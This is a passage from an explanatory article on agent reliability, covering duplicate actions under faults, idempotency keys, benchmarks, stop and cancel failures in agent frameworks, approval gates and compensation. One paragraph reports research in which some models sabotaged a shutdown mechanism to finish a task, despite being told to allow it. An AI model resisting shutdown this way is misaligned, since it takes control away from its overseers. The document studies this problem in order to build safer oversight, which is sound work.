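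All four are hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for one of the protocol's programming libraries, warns that they may not describe a tool faithfully and that clients should never base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers. In the original discussion, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information that it cannot trust. Under the protocol, each client decides how much weight to give a hint, based on the information it has about the server.

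Even an accurate yes-or-no hint cannot specify how long a call stays safe to repeat, which is the information the harness needs most. If a billing tool recognises repeats for 30 minutes, a call can be safe to repeat at 12:10 but unsafe at 13:00. The hint also does not give the client a key to send.

The Model Context Protocol has no standard field for an idempotency key. *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a proposed change to one of the protocol's libraries, added such a field so that a client could retry a timed-out call with the same key. A maintainer closed it because the specification had to change first, and explained that the protocol's developers had put off keys to a later proposal that nobody had yet filed. Model Context Protocol's list of proposals, which runs to October 2026, includes no accepted or final proposal on idempotency keys. A tool developer can still define the key as an ordinary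 argument.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client whose response stream breaks loses the request and must re-issue it under a new request ID. Because the ID changes, it can't serve as an idempotency key. The server should stop work on the old request "as soon as practical", which may be after a charge has gone through. A harness that automatically re-issues a charge without an idempotency key can therefore charge the customer twice while following the protocol correctly.

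### How often agents duplicate an action

Li used a benchmark called LIMBO to measure how much these differences matter. It simulates six services, for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database rows and software deployments. Agents carry out tasks such as billing several customers for an invoice and notifying the finance team. The benchmark injects twelve kinds of fault, including lost replies, misleading server errors, late commits, duplicate deliveries and half-finished batches. Eleven kinds of write are unsafe to repeat, and only two of them accept a key in the original version.

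The study covers nine models and 25,930 runs. A program compares each run with a ledger of every effect that took place. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once.

When the acknowledgement of a write was lost, the six most capable models duplicated the write in 0.5 per cent of runs, and two weaker models did so in 18 per cent. When the server returned an error for a write that had succeeded, those rates rose to 8 per cent and 47 per cent. An agent could resolve both faults by checking whether the write had succeeded, and the more capable models usually did.

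When an action committed late, checking for it before resending did not help. The capable models produced duplicates 56 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Waiting did not help either. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate, nearly all because they had allowed only for the documented delay in reading.

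When the network delivered a request twice, the duplicate rate for the capable models was 74 per cent, with little difference between them. The reply contains no sign of the problem, so only a key sent with the first request prevents the second execution.

When Li tested six models without the closing instruction, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 per cent on faults that a check could resolve, and from 58 to 71 per cent on late commits. Most business instructions do not mention doing things exactly once, so the main figures probably somewhat understate how often agents duplicate actions in practice.

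Capable models duplicated more writes when they could look them up in a list than when they could not, a result that runs against the usual advice to give agents more ways to check. They duplicated 28 per cent of writes with an up-to-date list, 31 per cent with a list that lagged, and 13 per cent with no list. Agents without a list turned to a human operator in 87 per cent of runs, while those with one trusted it even though it could not show a request still in transit.

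This finding is a weak argument for removing the list. The operator in the simulation could see the true state of every write that had returned an error, and always answered correctly after 15 simulated minutes. A real operator may have only the same incomplete list as the agent. The writes without a list also all came from one social media platform. The finding does show that an agent needs to know what a list can miss, as well as how to query it.

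### Keys compared with waiting

Li then ran four of the models on a version of the services in which every write that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Nothing forced the agents to use one. They attached keys in 98 per cent of the runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent:

| Fault | Duplicates, original services | Duplicates, keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
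| Reply lost after a commit | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after a commit | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left out the key or changed it. In the late-commit runs, agents resent a request under its original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68 per cent of those cases led to a duplicate. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries duplicated the action.

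Waiting is the main alternative when a service offers no idempotency keys. Li tested a harness that waited a set time after the original request, plus the documented read lag, then checked whether the original had taken effect before allowing a repeat. Late requests always took effect after 90 seconds in one setting, but took between 40 seconds and two hours in the other.

| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, variable delay | Mean time, variable delay |
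|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

When the delay was short and fixed, waiting did better than idempotency keys, because the harness enforced the wait while the agents sometimes misused their keys. A two-minute wait was enough in 99 per cent of cases. When delays varied, keys did better. A one-hour wait outlasted the delay in only 82 per cent of cases and took about fifty times as long as using keys. The percentages depend on the delays that Li chose to simulate, but waiting would do even worse if the longest delays were longer.

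### Services that ignore keys

Sending a key does nothing if the service doesn't check it. UndoBench (Sah et al.) tests this by comparing three ways of responding to a lost acknowledgement. Naive retry resends the call after any error. The second method does the same but attaches a key. The third keeps a client-side journal, a local record of the changes the agent has attempted, but cannot query the remote service.

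The main experiment consists of 2,880 paired trials, each with one undisturbed run and one run with a fault. The overall recovery rate of 46.72 per cent, against 83.54 per cent success in undisturbed runs, breaks down by method as follows:

| Method | Correct recovery, if the undisturbed run succeeded | Trials with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Retry with a key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
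| Client-side journal | 43.89% | 51.67% |

Keys prevented duplicates only where the service tracked them, so their overall results across the twelve tasks look disappointing. Only three services tracked keys: those for subscription renewals, wire transfers and one kind of webhook. On those three, agents with keys recovered in every eligible trial and caused no duplicates. Three other tasks resisted duplication for their own reasons, such as a database rule that rejected a second copy of the same schema change. All 436 trials with duplicates came from the remaining six tasks, where the services accepted the key but ignored it.

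The journal performed about as badly as naive retry because a log on the agent's side cannot show whether the service committed the change. Without that information, the harness eventually resent the request.

The two main models were small, with about 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more capable commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, but recovery was still only 21.48 per cent with naive retry and 33.20 per cent with keys. The harness fixed the recovery method in advance, which left the models little room to use better judgement. The difference between the two figures is statistically uncertain because the experiment had only twelve tasks.

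The clearest evidence came from changing the services. When all twelve services tracked keys, the commercial models recovered in 97.24 per cent of eligible trials, with no duplicates. Of the 21 failures, 17 occurred before the agent had called any tool, because the model's reply was empty or invalid.

Faults at other moments gave different results. When the request failed before the service had started work, every method recovered in roughly 78 per cent of eligible trials and caused no duplicates. When the fault struck halfway through a change, naive retry, keys and the journal never recovered in the eligible trials on the four tasks tested. Sah and colleagues conclude that a key for each call cannot repair an operation with several steps. The conclusion is plausible, but none of the services in those tasks tracked keys, so the experiment did not test the kind of service that Li's proof assumes,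 which resumes interrupted work.

### Justified retries and lucky ones

Both benchmarks mainly judge a retry by its result. An agent that resends a charge without evidence may still get the right result if the first request happened to be lost. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores whether the agent had permission to retry separately from what the retry caused and whether the agent finished the task.

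This rule lets an agent retry a request in two situations. The first is when the service guarantees that repeating this request under the same key has no second effect. The second is when the original request has ended without an effect and can no longer cause one in every state of the world that fits what the agent has observed and what the service promises. An empty list of charges does not meet the second condition if the list may be out of date or the request may still be in transit.

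Suppose the list is empty and the original request has either failed for good, not yet arrived, or gone through without appearing. The possible responses lead to the following numbers of charges:

| Response | Permitted? | Failed for good | Still on its way | Committed but hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | No | 1 | 2 | 2 |
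| Leave unresolved | Not a retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If an evaluation counted only duplicates, an agent would get full marks for always leaving the charge unresolved, even when it has a valid key and the company has not been paid. An agent that retries with a different key would score well whenever the original attempt had failed, if the evaluation counted only correct final states.

Liu and colleagues used this scoring to test how reliably models reuse the right key. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request, its original key and a full explanation of how keys worked. With no other key in the prompt, Luna reused the original in 40 of 40 decisions. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 decisions, retried with the invalid key in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19. When the same invalid key was labeled "Alternative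 key string", Luna chose correctly 39 times.

Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, chose the correct key every time. The test used four invented software tasks, with the models' extended reasoning turned off, so it does not estimate how often agents pick the wrong key in practice. Still, an agent's context can easily contain keys from other operations, for example in a tool's log. Luna's results are a good reason to design a harness so that the model does not choose the key.

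The test also allowed only one decision. In a related single-decision test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the action unresolved in all 128 cases. In Li's longer tasks, the same model duplicated 65 per cent of late writes. The tasks and settings differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an agent that declines to retry at first may well retry a few steps later.

### Model, harness or service

To find where the safeguard against duplicates should be, Li estimated how much of the explainable variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the tool's contract, meaning what the service promises about keys and reads. For faults that an immediate check could resolve, the model accounted for 53 per cent and the contract for 30. For late commits and repeated deliveries, the contract accounted for 81 per cent and the model for 8. Li separated the two kinds of fault only after seeing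 that the planned analysis mixed them, but the proofs give an independent reason to expect the difference.

A better model helps when a reply gets lost and the service has an up-to-date list to check. It can also recognise when no available check would show whether the action went through, and hand the action to a person. Switching models does little to help when the network delivers the same request twice.

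The harness appears to matter least in these results, where three commercial harnesses and a minimal one each duplicated between 26 and 30 per cent of writes. But Li injected every fault at the service and never crashed the harness. After a crash, the agent can reuse its key only if the harness saved it. The billing example depends on this, and Li's comparison could not measure it.

A badly designed harness can also make duplicate actions more likely. When Li added automatic retries of the kind many programming libraries perform by default, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent, because the harness repeated writes before the model received any error. A more careful safety layer, which checked before each retry, raised the share for the weakest model tested with it from 59 to 76 per cent. With GPT-6 Sol, however, the layer increased late-commit duplicates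 from 50 to 71 per cent. The layer's messages stated that it would verify before repeating anything, and the model asked the operator for help less often, although the layer, like the model, could not detect requests in transit.

The service itself has to guard against repeated deliveries and commits that take effect after an unknown delay. Li tested the limits of a harness by giving it information that no real harness has about which delayed requests would eventually take effect. On the original services, it still achieved exactly-once results in only 87 per cent of runs, and nearly all the remaining duplicates came from repeated deliveries of writes without keys.

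In the strongest arrangement, the service honours idempotency keys, and the harness creates one key for each intended action, saves it before sending and attaches it to every attempt, whatever the model proposes. Li also proposes that protocols require a way to look up every write and a published limit on how long a request can remain in transit.

A company that uses somebody else's service often cannot get any of this. The mail service in LIMBO, for example, accepts no keys, and nobody can recall a sent message. If the email about invoice 204 times out, the harness has to risk sending it twice or not at all. Most customers would forgive a second copy of an invoice, so resending it after a check is reasonable. If a 1,200-euro charge without a key times out, it is safer to leave it unresolved and hand it to a person.

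## What pausing, cancelling and timing out stop

An operator who takes over an unresolved charge will usually want to stop the agent first, so that it doesn't send the charge again or email the customer in the meantime. Stopping an agent is routine. In one person's harness logs, Joshi counted 40 turns that the person had stopped and 320 that had run to completion. But pressing Stop may end only part of the agent's work.

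### Five places where work can continue

The model's text is the easiest part to stop because it arrives as a stream, and the harness can close the connection to the AI provider. When Joshi pressed Stop during a reply, the turn ended at once.

Stopping the harness prevents new tool calls, but a shell command already running can continue unless the harness ends it. The command may also have started other processes. In 15 of 88 test runs, Joshi found tool processes still running one second after the harness exited.

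Stopping the tool may not stop a request that the payment service has already received, because the service may detect the closed connection only after it has captured the money.

Queued work doesn't have an open connection. If a service has accepted a charge, replied and put it in a queue, the harness and the tool can both exit long before the money moves. To stop the charge, somebody has to ask the service to cancel it. The same is true of a retry that a durable execution system has scheduled on another server.

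Each layer can stop while the next continues because the layers run as separate programs, often on separate machines. Stopping one program stops the next only if the next receives a signal or message in time and acts on it.

Typing "stop" into the conversation is less reliable still, because it only gives the model more text to respond to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt machines and AI systems, describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Perez cautions that such tests are stylised and don't show how often this happens in real use. Still, a model's output has no effect until a program executes it, so an operator can revoke that program's credentials or cut its connection, whatever the model writes.

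### Four guarantees an operator expects

Agent frameworks, the software libraries from which developers build harnesses, usually offer controls for pausing, cancelling and setting deadlines. Khan defines four guarantees that an operator would reasonably expect from them:

- **Approval:** while a run waits for a person's decision, none of the actions under the approval control takes effect.
- **Rejection:** an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
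- **Resumption:** when the run continues, each intended action takes effect at most once.
- **Cancellation:** once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

All four concern the moment an action commits, so a cancelled tool may keep computing as long as it doesn't then send an email or capture a payment.

No framework formally guarantees all this. Khan infers the guarantees from the names of the controls and from their documentation. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow waits, not just one branch. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to the developers to decide which are bugs.

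### Tests on six frameworks

Khan tested the guarantees with small workflows that used ordinary functions in place of a model, so the results reflect only the frameworks. The tests gave these results:

| Framework | Acted beside a paused approval? | Acted twice on resuming? | Acted after cancellation? | Acted after a reported timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Threaded tools only | Yes |
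| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, with a threaded tool | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Threaded tools only | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Threaded tools only | No |
| CrewAI | No approval control before actions | No result | Yes, with a threaded tool | No, but it reported the timeout late |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before acting failed the first test, because they paused only the branch of the workflow that was waiting for approval, while an action in a parallel branch went ahead. Suppose an agent requests two actions in one step, charging a card, which needs approval, and emailing the customer a receipt. By the time the operator rejects the charge, the customer already has a receipt for a payment that never happened.

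In every failing test, the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could relay a rejection, so a faster decision would not have helped.

To check that the result didn't depend on a few hand-written examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval and one to three actions. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, and steps in the same round can run in parallel. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. A developer using LangGraph can therefore prevent an action from taking effect during the pause by placing it after the approval instead of in parallel with it.

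Both versions of LangGraph resume at the start of the interrupted node, so approving a receipt repeats a card charge made earlier in the same node. The three frameworks that passed this test save completed work and reuse it when the run resumes.

Whether a cancelled tool stops can depend on how its developer wrote it, which an operator can't tell from the Stop button. Asynchronous Python code regularly returns control to the framework, which can stop it at those points. A tool on a separate thread doesn't return control this way, and its action took effect after the cancellation in all five Python frameworks. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code continued after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation.

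The frameworks varied most in how they handled timeouts. The OpenAI framework rejects a timeout on any tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had taken effect, then reported a timeout. No action came after that report, but an operator who read "timed out" as "did not happen" would still be wrong. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program.

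A "No" in the table applies only to the setup Khan tested. LlamaIndex passed the timeout test, but Khan found a public report of a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

### How often an action escapes a pause

The approval failure happens only when a model requests an action in parallel with the one that triggers the pause. Khan ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks chosen to encourage this. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from zero with a DeepSeek model to 44 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever a model requested the actions together, LangGraph carried one out during the pause.

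Those tasks exaggerate the everyday risk. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, two models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. But of GPT-4o's 52 batches that included an action needing approval, 9 still combined two consequential actions. GPT-4o also requested both actions together in all 500 runs on five tasks that called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team.

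These models are older than the best current ones, which may behave differently. Either way, an approval control is a weak safeguard if it works only when the model happens to act one step at a time.

### What a durable execution system changes

Using a durable execution system does not necessarily prevent these failures. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, with its automatic retries limited to a single attempt, and it passed only the resumption test. In that test, Temporal did not repeat an action completed before the approval, even after Khan shut down the program and had a new one replay the full history.

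A parallel action still went ahead while Temporal's record showed the workflow waiting for a decision. Nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count this as a departure from documented behavior. Cancellation worked only if the tool regularly reported back to Temporal, because a tool receives cancellations by reporting back. A tool that didn't report back completed its action after the cancellation, and one that overran its deadline completed its action after the timeout was reported.

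### A gate for every action

Khan's proposed remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each action may proceed. Before a tool charges a card, it submits the charge to the gate, identified by the run and a key for that particular action. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
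3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool contacts the payment service only after the gate releases the charge. A parallel branch can still run during a pause, but the gate also holds any action there that needs approval. Lookups and other harmless work continue. When Khan repeated the 1,200 model runs with the gate in place, no action took effect during a pause.

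The protection works only if every action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool acts without permission and nobody gets a warning. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block the tools from reaching anything on the network except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service. Tools that act by writing to shared files need a separate restriction.

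The gate can't recall an action that it has already released. If the harness crashes after the gate releases the charge but before sending it, the customer never pays, yet the gate rejects the charge as a duplicate when the harness restarts and resubmits it. Rejecting duplicates prevents a second charge, but an operator still has to find out whether the first one happened, as with an intent record that has no result.

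A held action can also wait indefinitely if nobody decides on it. Khan's solution is a timer that rejects the action after a set period.

### A stop that reported the wrong result

Even when a stop can't end an action, the harness can report accurately what happened. Card S2 in Joshi's catalogue of harness rules covers both stopping and reporting. After a stop, no new tool or model request may start, and the harness must withdraw any open approval requests and stop any helper agents the main agent has started. Anything it later reports to the model about the stop must be true. The program must also finish its closing tasks and exit with the correct status code.

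Joshi recommends checking for a stop before every tool call, instead of once per step, so that a tool doesn't start just after the run is stopped. Approval requests need a similar safeguard, because otherwise someone could click Allow on an old request and start an action in a stopped run.

Joshi's own harness broke the last two rules. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual shortcut for stopping a program, four seconds into a 30-second shell command. The harness immediately recorded that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command ran to completion and made its change. The harness waited for it to finish and exited after about 30 seconds with status code 0, which conventionally means success. This happened in all three trials.

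An operator who trusted the word "aborted" in the log might therefore have run the command again. If the command had been a script charging twenty customers, the second run would have charged all twenty again. A timeout produced a similar error in a single test. The harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running and made its change, holding up the turn for 45 seconds.

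When Joshi killed the same harness mid-command, it correctly reported the outcome as unknown, so the crash left a more accurate record than the deliberate stop. These tests ran without the harness's usual window, so they don't show whether a stop from that window behaves the same way.

Joshi suggests giving the model different messages for a call that did not run and one that did not finish. Using one label for both can hide the difference. According to *Interrupt Agent*, a guide to another agent framework, AgentScope, interrupting a paused agent marks each pending tool call as interrupted by the user so that the conversation can continue from a consistent state. The agent may be waiting for a tool that runs outside the framework, and that tool could still complete its action after the call has been marked as interrupted.

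### Cancelling a request to a tool server

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol describes cancellation as optional. To cancel a request, a client should send a notification with the request's ID and, optionally, a reason. Closing an HTTP connection also counts as a request to cancel, but neither method confirms to the client that the server stopped in time.

Whether a running tool stops after a cancellation or a lost connection depends on the server's software. Model Context Protocol's library for Ruby doesn't force a tool to end, so a long-running tool has to check for a cancellation itself and exit early. In the C# library, according to Model Context Protocol, losing the client's connection cancels the tool in one mode, while in another the cancellation signal lasts for the whole session.

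Cancelling can also destroy evidence. When a tool finishes after a cancellation, the Ruby library withholds its reply, as the protocol requires. Suppose an operator cancels a charge just as the payment service captures the money. The tool receives confirmation of the payment, but the server doesn't pass it on, so the harness has no record of whether the charge went through. A tool server should therefore keep its own record of results it doesn't send.

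### Changing the task partway through

People also interrupt agents to correct them. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested such interruptions in 165 tasks on simulated websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a map service. About 60 per cent of the way through each task, a message from the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the original request or withdrew a detail. The website stayed as the agent had left it.

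The best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55 per cent of the tasks with an added requirement within 30 further actions. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 22 per cent. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. These models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

Changes an agent made before an interruption can cause it to fail afterwards. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university and had already entered a starting point on the map when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and recalculated both routes before answering.

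The same mistake could affect invoice 204. If the user lowers the price to 1,000 euros after the agent has inserted the invoice, the agent has to both charge the new amount and correct the database row, which still shows 1,200 euros. Zou and colleagues found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. They scored only whether agents achieved the final goal, so their results don't show how often agents found and reversed earlier changes.

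### Halting "in a safe state"

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that only ends the process is therefore not enough. The Act may not class an ordinary billing agent as high-risk, in which case this rule would not apply to it.

Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify what a safe state is, who may order a halt or what evidence they need. Only seven of the forty AI governance documents that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

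The safe way to stop a machine depends on the machine. Anyone can press the emergency button on an escalator, and stopping it at once usually protects the people on it. A chemical plant may be more dangerous after a sudden stop, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so trained operators shut it down in a fixed order. Standards for industrial machinery recognise both cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

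Perez compares agents to the chemical plant in that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to deal with each of them. A reasonable definition of a safe state for the billing agent would be that no new action can start and every earlier action is either settled or listed for somebody to check.

A stricter standard would require that operators be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as pause, redirect and stop them, and would make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reverting its effects. This would address a weakness of stop buttons, since halting an agent doesn't refund a customer. But nobody can guarantee that every action is reversible. An operator can restore a ledger file from a copy but can't undo the effect of an email that a customer has already read. For actions like that, the only reliable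 protection is a control that blocks them until someone approves them.

### Stopping at once or at the next safe boundary

A harness can halt immediately or continue to the next safe boundary, a point where no action is half-finished and the log is up to date. In the billing task, one such boundary is after the harness records the result of the charge and before it starts on the ledger.

The case for halting immediately is strongest when the agent is doing harm. If it is charging hundreds of customers the wrong amount, each second of delay may add another charge to refund. Waiting also relies on the agent's software reaching the boundary, which may never happen if a tool hangs. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, the operator has little reason to let it finish anything.

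The case for waiting is that an abrupt halt can leave a batch half-written, money reserved but not collected, or a lock file that blocks the next attempt. It can also cut off a reply that was about to arrive. For example, killing the harness half a second after it sends a charge doesn't cancel the charge, but does prevent the harness from recording the result.

The better choice differs between new actions and those already under way. Blocking new actions immediately has little cost and prevents most further harm, so a stop should always do that. What to do with an action in progress depends on what an interruption would leave behind:

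- The harness can safely cut off an open database transaction if it hasn't sent the commit command, because the database will roll it back.
- If it has sent a single request to a payment service, it should normally wait a short time for the reply.
- If a script is working through a long list of harmful changes, the harness should kill it, even though somebody will then have to check each item.

Every wait needs a deadline, after which the harness ends whatever it can and marks the rest as unknown. Developers also have to decide in advance where it is safe to stop, because an operator under pressure can't work that out from a running script.

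Revoking the agent's credentials is a useful last resort because it doesn't depend on the agent or the harness. However, it may not stop requests that a service has already accepted, and it can block clean-up as well as harm. If the agent's payment credentials are the only ones, the operator may be unable to look up or refund a charge after revoking them. The operator should therefore have separate credentials that still work after the agent's are revoked.

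## Undoing a change: rollback, restoration and compensation

Stopping an agent prevents further changes but leaves the earlier ones in place. Suppose the agent finishes the billing task, and the operator then learns that the customer had cancelled the order a week earlier. The company should never have created the invoice, charged the card, added the ledger line or sent the email. The operator must now deal with four changes in four systems, and no single command reverses them all.

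### Three ways to undo a change

Rollback can cancel work only before it commits. It would have worked on invoice 204 only if the harness had opened a transaction and not yet sent the commit command. PostgreSQL would then have discarded a row that no other user had seen, leaving at most a gap in the invoice numbers.

Restoration puts a system back to an earlier saved copy. The operator could copy this morning's version of the ledger over the current one. That would remove the agent's line, along with every line anyone else has added since.

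Compensation is a new action that offsets a committed one. The operator refunds the 1,200 euros, and the customer's statement shows both a charge and a refund. The payment company may keep its fee, and the money may take days to arrive. If the charge emptied the customer's account and their rent payment bounced, the refund doesn't reverse the bounced payment. The committed invoice also needs compensation. The operator could delete the row, but accounting rules often require a credit note, a second document that cancels the invoice.

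| Method | In the billing task | When it works | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Discard the uncommitted invoice | Before the commit | Perhaps a skipped invoice number |
| Restoration | Put back this morning's ledger | If a good copy exists | None of the work done since the copy |
| Compensation | Refund the charge | If the service offers an offsetting action | Both entries, fees and any knock-on effects |

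None of these methods works on the email. The customer's mail server has accepted the message, so there is no uncommitted work to cancel, and the company can't delete the message because it has no access to the customer's mailbox. Some mail programs have a recall command, but it generally works only within one organisation, and it doesn't help if the customer has already read the email. The operator can send a correction, but the original email remains and the customer may already have acted on it.

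### Which actions are reversible

Jim Gray's 1981 paper *The Transaction Concept* sorts actions by whether a system can or must undo them. If a transaction fails, the system doesn't need to undo unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, but it can and must undo protected actions, such as updating a database row. Real actions, such as a cash machine dispensing banknotes, are permanent once done.

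The email is a real action in this scheme, and the invoice row is a protected one until it commits. The card charge fits less well, because nobody can return the customer's account to its earlier state, but the payment company will refund the money. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a system for running agents' tool calls as transactions, puts such effects in a separate class, those that are reversible at a cost.

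They also distinguish effects that a program can delay from those that must happen at once. An edit to a local file can wait in a private copy until the task is finished. In their example of an effect that can't wait, an agent explores three travel plans in parallel and has to make real reservations to learn the prices and availability it needs to choose one.

A program may be able to delay an effect even if nobody can reverse it. Nobody can unsend the email about invoice 204, but no other step in the task depends on its having been sent, so the harness can hold it briefly until the charge and the ledger line are settled.

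### Sagas

Database engineers faced work too long for a single transaction well before agents existed. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that long transactions can severely slow a busy system, and that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga in 1987. A saga is a series of small transactions, each of which commits separately and has its own compensating action.

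If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the steps and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on their compensations, then a saga either completes every step or, if it has to give up after step *j*, runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For the billing task, the steps would be:

1. *T*₁ inserts and commits invoice 204. *C*₁ issues a credit note for it.
2. *T*₂ charges the card. *C*₂ refunds the charge.
3. *T*₃ adds the ledger line. *C*₃ adds a second line that reverses it.
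4. *T*₄ sends the email. It has no compensation beyond a correction.

Suppose the disk is full and the ledger step fails permanently. The harness refunds the charge before issuing the credit note, because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If it cancelled the invoice first, the billing system might reject the refund because the invoice is no longer open.

The email comes last because the company cannot unsend it. If only the email fails, retrying it is usually better than refunding a correct payment.

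A saga leaves unfinished work visible. A colleague can see invoice 204 between *T*₁ and *C*₁ and might include it in a sales report, which the credit note won't correct.

Compensations can fail too. The customer may have closed the card account, or the company's balance with the payment service may be too low to cover the refund. The harness can retry or use another route, such as a bank transfer. If those attempts fail, a person has to take over. Atomix, for instance, tries a failed compensation up to three times, with growing pauses, and then logs it for an operator. The harness should hold back the credit note until the refund goes through, since otherwise the company would have a payment with no invoice to match it.

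The hardest case is a refund request that times out. The harness should retry it only with the original idempotency key. Without a key, a service that caps refunds at the amount the customer paid will still block a second full refund, but it could issue a partial refund of 300 euros twice without exceeding the cap.

### Compensating a charge that may not exist

A saga assumes that the harness knows which steps completed. After an interruption it often doesn't, and compensating "just in case" can do harm. Suppose the charge timed out, the order turns out to be cancelled, and the operator wants the customer to end up neither richer nor poorer. The operator could request a refund of that particular charge or send the customer a separate payment of 1,200 euros:

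| State of the charge | Refund tied to the charge | Separate payment |
|---|---|---|
| Never happened, and can't any more | The service rejects it, and the accounts balance | The customer gains 1,200 euros |
| Still in transit | The service rejects it, then the charge arrives, and the customer loses 1,200 euros | The accounts balance once the charge arrives |
| Went through | The accounts balance | The accounts balance |

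Each choice is wrong in at least one row. The tied refund is safer because it can't refund money that was never charged, but a harness that treats the rejection as proof that there is nothing to undo will be wrong whenever the charge arrives later.

If the service can cancel the original request and guarantee that it won't take effect later, the operator should do that first. If it can't, but the charge carried an idempotency key that is still valid, the operator can resend the charge under the same key. The charge then definitely exists, and the operator can refund it. This may mean charging a customer who owes nothing, and it may incur a fee, but the result is known. If neither option is available, the operator has to wait for evidence of whether the charge went through.

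Deletion is a riskier form of compensation. Suppose the agent tries to insert invoice 204 and the database rejects it because a colleague has already created an invoice with that number. If the harness tries to undo the failed step by deleting invoice 204, it deletes the colleague's work. A compensating deletion should therefore match the identifier of the agent's action as well as the invoice number.

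### Holding effects back

Atomix delays whatever it can. It gives each tool call a number, or epoch, that marks its place in the order of work. For each resource, such as a file or a customer's record, it tracks a frontier, the point before which all work has finished. A group of calls may commit only when the frontier of every resource it touches has reached the group's epoch. If agent A is working on a customer's record at epoch 5 and agent B at epoch 6, B can't commit until A is done.

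If Atomix has to abandon a group, it discards the effects it was holding and compensates for those that had already taken place, starting with the ones that depend on others. It holds back irreversible effects until they are cleared, for example by a person.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 30 tasks from each of the agent benchmarks WebArena (tasks on websites), OSWorld (tasks on a computer desktop) and τ-bench (customer-service conversations). They injected a fault into 30 per cent of tool calls.

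| Method | WebArena | OSWorld | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Restore a snapshot and retry | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| Compensation without retries | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| No protection | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

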